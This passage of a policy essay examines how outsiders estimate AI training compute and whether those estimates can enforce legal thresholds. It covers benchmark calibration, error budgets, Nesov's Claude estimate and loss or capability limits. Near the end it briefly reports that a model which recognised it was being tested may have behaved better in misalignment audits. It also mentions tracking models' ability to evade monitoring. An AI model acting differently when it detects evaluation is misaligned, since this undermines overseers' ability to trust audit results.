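We can use DeepSeek's models to estimate how much each effect contributes. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3 with better post-training but no long reasoning. This raised its ECI by about 4 points to 137.1, equivalent to using 2.3 to 2.8 times as much pretraining compute. R1 still scored 2.6 points higher, though it had different RL as well as longer reasoning. These estimates are rough because the 90% intervals for the two versions of V3 overlap.

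### The acceleration in 2024

If RL and longer reasoning raised scores without much more pretraining, capability should have started to grow faster once developers adopted them. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

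Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations by fitting curves to older data and checking how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, so models have less chance to benefit from long attempts. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

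The timing only roughly fits an explanation based on RL and reasoning. The estimated change in the ECI came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers also adopted RL, longer reasoning and higher test-time compute over the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated all depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works especially well because a computer can check the answers.

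OpenAI's loss curve also supports this explanation. The curve has a flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from it that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

### Why older calibrations overestimate pretraining compute

A benchmark check learns from its reference models how many points a given amount of pretraining adds. If those models had little RL and answered briefly, the fitted line has no term for either effect. For a reasoning model, the real relation is closer to

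score = q + s × log₁₀ C + r + t,

where C is pretraining compute, s is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds, q is the starting level, r is the gain from RL and t is the gain from longer reasoning. An outsider who omits r and t will attribute their points to pretraining, and the estimate will be too high by a factor of 10^((r + t)/s). With s between 9 and 11, a combined gain of 6 points makes the estimate 3.5 to 4.6 times too high, and 20 points make it 66 to 167 times too high.

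Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a useful example because Anthropic has commented on its compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Based on the 10.5-point gap between the two models in Anthropic's scores, 3.7 Sonnet would have used 9 to 15 times as much, or 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Simon Willison's Weblog quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who had heard from Anthropic that 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The score-based estimate is therefore more than three times too high, even though 3.7 Sonnet came out only eight months after 3.5 Sonnet.

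The error also grows if the outsider keeps using old reference models. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If RL and reasoning account for the 8-point difference, ignoring them inflates the compute estimate by another factor of 5 to 8 each year. Correcting fully for both this and the algorithmic progress discussed earlier would count some gains twice, because the sixfold annual estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already includes reasoning models.

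The overestimate is smaller for total training compute, because that total includes RL. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁵ for RL, and the estimate from the scores is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate is four times the pretraining compute but only twice the total.

### Testing the base model

Testing the base model, as it was at the end of pretraining, excludes the effect of RL and most of the benefit of long reasoning. This requires either the base weights or an API that serves them, plus reference scores from other base models. Outsiders can do this for open models whose developers release the base weights as well as the final ones. For closed models, the developer would have to provide access. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could in principle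 test base models.

Errors from benchmark noise and differences in training efficiency would remain. Epoch AI's benchmark method had a 90% error of about a factor of 5 even without reasoning models, so this correction would at best return the check to roughly that accuracy.

Developers also decide where pretraining ends. They can include worked reasoning in the pretraining data, which makes the base model better at the same tasks that RL targets. Kaplan, as 机器之心 reports, warns that a developer facing a limit on pretraining loss could make the base model look worse by changing how it lowers the learning rate, or by moving ordinary next-token training into the RL stage. These changes need not make the final product worse, and customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. The same changes could make a base model's compute look smaller, so an evaluator would need to know how the developer produced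 the checkpoint.

### Limiting or disabling reasoning

Setting the same token limit for every model is easier, because it requires only an API that lets users cap output and reports how many tokens each answer used. It prevents one model from scoring higher just because the evaluator let it run longer. Models still differ in how much they gain from each token, partly because of RL. A token also takes more compute in a larger model, so equal token limits do not mean equal test-time compute.

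A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks, while a high one favors newer models that can use it, and older reference models may gain little from it. AISI recommends measuring scores at many limits, which would at least show whether a score is still rising as the limit increases. This can be expensive, since one attempt with 50 million tokens would cost $500 at $10 per million tokens.

Disabling reasoning, if the provider allows it, removes more of the effect of longer reasoning on scores. Outsiders can do this with some closed models, as Epoch AI did when timing recent GPT and Claude models. Direct answers may also follow pretraining more closely. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss fell.

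Testing a model without long reasoning does not remove RL's effect on its direct answers. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 gained 4 points without long reasoning, so its compute estimate would still have been about 2.5 times too high relative to the original version. A model can also write its reasoning into the visible answer unless the evaluator limits the answer's length. If RL has made a model depend on long reasoning, the estimate may instead be too low, because the model may do worse without it than an older model with the same pretraining.

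Product names don't show how much of the gap between two models' scores comes from reasoning. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an ECI of 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6. If both use the same base model, the estimate of its pretraining compute would differ by a factor of 24 to 48 depending on which score was used. If they use different base models, some of the gap could reflect a real difference in pretraining.

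### Modeling RL as a separate term

The most complete correction would be to estimate the gains from RL and reasoning instead of trying to remove them. An outsider would fit scores to pretraining compute, RL compute and the number of tokens per answer, using models for which all three are known. To calculate RL compute, the outsider would need the developer to disclose the number of training steps, the number of attempts per step, their average length, how many it discarded and whether it used a reference model.

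Few developers publish all of this, and the fit would need models with different combinations of pretraining and RL. If every model with more pretraining also had more RL, an evaluator could not separate the two effects. Intermediate RL checkpoints would help, because the pretrained model stays the same while RL compute changes. The evaluator could test several checkpoints with the same token limit and fit Khatri and colleagues' curve to the results. But a curve fitted to one recipe may have the wrong ceiling for another, and the evaluator would need to check it on the benchmarks used for the compute claim.

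A single final score would still not show how much of each kind of compute the developer had used. On Anthropic's index, o3's score of 149 could come from a base model like GPT-4o's, with RL and reasoning adding 22 points, or from one like GPT-4.5's, with RL and reasoning adding 12. Testing the base model or measuring its pretraining loss could distinguish these cases.

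## Are the checks precise enough to police a legal compute threshold?

Applying a legal threshold only requires knowing whether a model's training compute is above or below it. An estimate that is off by a factor of 3 is good enough for a model far from the threshold, but even a 10% error can put a model close to it on the wrong side. The usefulness of a check therefore depends on how many models are near the threshold as well as on the size of the check's error.

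### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. As Heim and Koessler explain, the provider then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, not just pretraining compute.

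California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), all developers of models above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027.

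The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a provider estimate its total training compute by any method that, in its best judgment, is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a case where this matters. The plain rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining, and the corrected estimates go up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is 21% more. A provider could report the lower figure, be within the tolerance and still be on the wrong side of the line. (The EU's definition would also add the RL and the specialist models, which makes it more likely that the true total is above 10²⁵.)

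### An error budget for outsiders

Outsiders can't get close to 30%. The table combines the errors for a closed model whose size is estimated from a recall test and whose token count is estimated from other developers' usual practice. Each factor is a rough 90% range, and the last column assumes that the errors are independent.

| Source of error | Factor | Combined factor so far |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3 | 3 |
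| Training tokens | 2 | 3.7 |
| Share of parameters that are active | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| RL and other later stages | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Compute that the 6 × N × D rule leaves out | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The fourth row assumes that later stages add between zero and as much compute as pretraining. An outsider who multiplies the pretraining estimate by 1.4 to account for them would then be off by at most a factor of 1.4 in either direction. This range could be too narrow if RL keeps growing as fast as it has, but for now the uncertainty about later stages barely changes the combined factor. The rule's own error changes it even less. Knowing the exact number of training tokens would only reduce the combined factor to 4.2, because the size and the active share would still be uncertain.

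Published weights help much more because they give the total and active parameter counts exactly. The only remaining errors come from the token count, the later training stages and what the rule omits, and together they amount to a factor of 2.2.

Combining methods may not give an outsider a much better estimate than one method alone. Estimates from benchmark scores have an error factor of about 5.6 when the reference models are a year old. Averaging such an estimate with one from size and tokens would reduce the factor to 3.2 if the two errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Training mostly on code and synthetic exercises may produce a model that recalls few facts but scores well on benchmarks, pushing the two estimates apart, while other choices push both in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would have an error factor of 4.2.

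All of these numbers are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that closed models resemble the open ones used for calibration, and that nobody is trying to fool the check.

### The odds of landing on the wrong side

Suppose a model's true compute is r times the threshold and the estimate has a 90% factor of f. The chance that the estimate falls below the threshold is

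Φ(−1.645 × ln r / ln f),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 1.645 appears because a 90% range extends that many standard deviations to each side. If f is 4 and r is 2, the chance is Φ(−0.82), or about one in five.

| True compute relative to the threshold | Developer's own estimate (f = 1.3) | Published weights (f = 2.2) | Two independent methods (f = 3.2) | Closed model (f = 4.9) |
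|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 13% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 1% | 20% | 28% | 34% |
| 2 times | Under 0.1% | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 times | Under 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| 5 times | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 times | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

The same percentages apply to models below the threshold. A closed model trained with half the threshold compute has a 24% chance of being estimated above the threshold, which would put an honest developer under suspicion.

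For a closed model whose training compute is within 20% of the threshold, the check is barely more accurate than chance. It is almost always right at ten times the threshold, but few developers would try to deny a training run of that size.

### How many models are near the line?

Kumar and Manning forecast that, by the end of 2028, developers will have released 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (median; 90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (median; 90% interval 45 to 148). Going by these medians, 84 models would fall between the two thresholds.

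Their model also implies that there is no natural gap in training compute at which to set a threshold. Under their model, if AI models are grouped by tenfold increases in training compute, each group uses about ten times as much compute in total as the group below it. Each AI model in the higher group also uses about ten times as much, so the two groups contain roughly the same number of models.

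If the 84 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 58 of them lie within a factor of 4.9 below 10²⁶. If the 81 larger models are spread evenly on the same scale between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸, about 28 of them lie within a factor of 4.9 above 10²⁶. The uncertain band would then contain about 86 of the 165 models, more than half.

Most of these models would still end up on the correct side of the line. With a factor of 4.9 for every model, we would expect about 14 models to be wrongly placed above the line and 7 below it. If all the developers published their weights, those numbers would fall to about 7 and 3.

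Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts faster growth, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. The paper counts models that share a pretraining run as one, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so a law that treated each release separately would cover more.

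Both forecasts are from the first half of 2025 and rely on Epoch AI's database, where many figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders. If those estimates are too high, as Anthropic says they typically are for its own models, fewer models are above 10²⁶ than the forecasts imply, and more are just below it. Developers may also choose to stop just short of a threshold, which would put more models close to it, where the checks work worst. The forecasts don't account for this because they extrapolate past behavior.

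### Anthropic's disclosure and Nesov's estimate

Anthropic provided a test of outside estimates in December 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov explained what might have gone wrong with his estimate.

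The original estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens. The rule then gives

6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (78 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Because the number of tokens was proportional to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Overestimating the size by a factor of 2 would therefore overestimate compute by a factor of 4.

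Nesov estimated the model's size from the price of using it, assuming a profit margin and that Anthropic's chips ran at 60 to 70% of their rated bandwidth or speed when answering users. If the chips run at a lower percentage, each token costs more to generate, and a smaller model is enough to explain the same price.

Nesov first considered a model of half the size with a quarter of the compute. That would require a utilization of only about 30%. Nesov instead settled on a combination of smaller changes:

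| Assumption | Original | Revised | Effect on the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization when answering users | 60 to 70% | About 40% | Active parameters fall to 450 billion, which divides compute by 2.1 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 | Divides compute by 2 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit | None directly, but chips perform half as many operations per second |
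| Training hardware | 50,000 H100 chips' worth | 25,000 H100 chips' worth | Consistent with a quarter of the compute |

The revised model trained on 27 trillion tokens, and the rule gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the original figure.

The hardware assumptions fit this total. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and half as many 16-bit ones. At 40% utilization, the original run would take about 87 days on 50,000 chips in 8-bit arithmetic, and the revised run would take about 84 days on 25,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. Outsiders who knew only how long training took could not tell the two versions apart.

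The revision is reasonable, but Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the result can't count as evidence that the statement is true. Other combinations of assumptions fit just as well. For example, training a model with 325 billion active parameters on the original 120 tokens per parameter would have taken 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same total.

It is also unclear whether the original estimate was wrong, because Anthropic did not say which models were below 10²⁶. Nesov infers that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it and Opus 5.0 possibly was, while the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more.

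If the revised figure is right, the original estimate was off by a factor of 4.1. This is within the error budget's factor of 4.9, so a single error of this size is not very surprising. Applied to the original estimate, the error budget would have given a range of 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and about a one-in-eight chance that the true figure was below the threshold.

A consistent error would be worse, because averaging more estimates of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Anthropic says that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models. With a fourfold upward bias on top of the ordinary error, a model trained with half the threshold compute would have a 76% chance of being estimated above the threshold.

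Continued pretraining can also push a model over the threshold between releases. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both keep training existing base models and release successive checkpoints. A model with 450 billion active parameters that had used 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross 10²⁶ after another 10 trillion tokens. The law could then apply to a small update but not to its predecessor, and an outsider would have little chance of noticing the difference.

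An error of this size may not matter for larger models. Nesov also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next big pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but both figures are far above 10²⁶. A company that trains even one model above that threshold becomes a frontier developer under California's law, so uncertainty about its smaller models affects only the duties that apply to each model separately.

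### Using the checks to decide whose records to request

A regulator could still use checks this imprecise to decide where to look. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using compute thresholds themselves as an initial filter that triggers closer scrutiny. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 in similar terms, as a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

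The regulator should set the trigger for requesting records well below the legal line. To catch 95% of closed models trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to request records whenever an estimate exceeded 10²⁶ / 4.9, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies roughly 139 such requests by the end of 2028, including 58 for models below the line. That seems manageable, since an honest developer would only have to show its chip-hours, training logs and token counts.

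Regulators can also use published weights to rule models out. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 333 trillion pretraining tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as many as Qwen3's 36 trillion. A regulator could safely leave it alone unless its developer used an enormous amount of compute on RL or synthetic data. A model with a trillion active parameters would need only 17 trillion tokens, so its size alone would justify a request.

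One objection is that a regulator with the power to demand records could demand them from every developer. With a few dozen large developers, this might be the better policy. The regulator would then use the checks mainly to test the records, for example by showing that the published model is larger than the one in the logs.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't test models they can't access. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The last scores 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, 6.9 points above its best released model. A system that relied on public access would miss the models a regulator might most want to know about.

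The independent evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit could fill this gap. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring them in from several organizations, and it also reports how it allocates its compute. Heim and Koessler suggest compute providers as another source of records, because they can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing proprietary details. But a developer that owns its data centers has no such provider.

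### Using the checks as proof

The argument for letting a regulator fine a developer based on a model-based check is that developers control the records and may falsify or withhold them. If the finished model could never count as evidence, a developer that kept poor records would be better off than one that kept good ones.

Most developers are probably honest, so an estimate far above a developer's claim is more likely to be an error than it first appears. Suppose 1 in 20 developers understates its compute. A developer claims 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a closed model, and the estimate is 2 × 10²⁶, four times the claim and twice the threshold. With a 90% factor of 4.9, an estimate that high is only 2.8 times as likely if the true figure is 2 × 10²⁶ as it is if the claim is true. The chance that the developer understated its compute therefore rises from 5% to about 13%.

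With published weights and a factor of 2.2, the same gap would raise the chance that the developer is dishonest to about 78%. That would justify an investigation, but a regulator would be unlikely to want to impose a $1 million fine with a one-in-five chance that the developer is innocent. Both calculations also favor the accuser because they assume that a dishonest developer's true figure would exactly equal the estimate.

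To be 95% confident that a closed model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a regulator would need an estimate of at least 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a higher one after accounting for most developers being honest. A developer could exceed the threshold severalfold and the estimate would probably still be too low to show it with that confidence.

A lower bound would be much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what is typical. If an outsider had the weights and could show that training used at least some number of tokens, they could use that number and the parameter count to prove a minimum amount of compute. But no one has a tested method for showing this from the model alone. In practice, proof would have to come from records, witnesses or the compute provider.

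### Lowering the line

Another response is to move the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. This would make leading laboratories' models much easier to classify. If an Opus 4 model used 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate uncertain by a factor of 4.9 would put the model on the wrong side of 10²⁶ about 37% of the time, but on the wrong side of 10²⁵ only 2% of the time.

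With a lower threshold, the uncertain cases would be smaller models, and there would be about as many of them. The law would also cover roughly twice as many models by the end of 2028. Limiting the lower threshold to large developers would keep most small companies out, and a regulator can check revenue much more easily than compute.

Epoch AI's forecast leads it to nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering the threshold, because more efficient training makes models below a fixed threshold more dangerous, but also for raising it if evidence shows that models near it are harmless.

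A threshold could also move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering all models within a factor of 10 of the largest run would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But outsiders would have to estimate the compute of both the model and the largest run. If each estimate had an independent error of a factor of 4.9, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of 9.5, nearly as large as the rule's factor of 10.

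### Replacing compute with a measure of loss or capability

It may make more sense to regulate capability than compute if outsiders can measure a model's capability directly but can only infer its compute. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has made compute a poor guide to what a model can do. On this view, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and RL, but the total for a single run would be much less useful for predicting the resulting model's capability.

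Pachocki prefers loss, which developers can measure before RL begins and which does not saturate as benchmarks do. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, is unsure that loss is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report a decline of 0.156 a year for 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, so a limit in that range would have to come into force very soon to have any effect.

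A common limit would also need a common unit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which by itself gives Anthropic's models a lower loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte on a shared test set would fix this fairly easily.

Gaming the measure is harder to prevent. As an extreme example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never outputs the letter "Z". It would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude if the auditors can read the training code and data and briefly train the model to bring out hidden abilities. But it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a developer might have good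 reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than predicting the next token.

Even if developers complied honestly with a limit on loss, it would not restrict reinforcement learning (RL). Such a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, although o3 is more capable. Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed base-model loss, the capabilities of open reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the open frontier (95% interval: 35 to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

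Kaplan also worries that such a cap would push developers toward smaller base models with much more RL, which could be less safe. Anthropic post-trained four models of different sizes at the same time. In automated audits, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan is right to call this evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior.

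Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, even an imperfect one, because developers could amend the standard as problems appear. They worry most that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit later ended, or someone stole the algorithms, capabilities could jump. They would therefore limit algorithmic research as well.

A limit on measured capability would cover the effects of RL. It would also be harder to game, since a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The measurement is fairly precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 was only about 3 points wide.

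But a legal threshold would need a fixed version of the index, and indexes change. Epoch AI rebuilt its index in November 2026, and Anthropic's version gives o3 a slightly different score. The law would also have to specify how many tokens a model may use, whether it may reason and who runs the tests. Without such rules, a developer could move a model across the threshold by changing its settings.

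Capability tests also come too late for some purposes. Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter largely because developers can estimate it before training begins, when a duty to secure the weights or notify a regulator is most useful. They accept that capability is a better proxy for risk, and suggest using it after training to decide which safeguards a model needs. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but developers can still estimate compute in advance.

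Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Evaluators inside the companies would test the strongest internal models, possibly during a pause before a company used a new model for its own research. With access to the training logs, those evaluators could also read the compute total directly instead of inferring it from the model.
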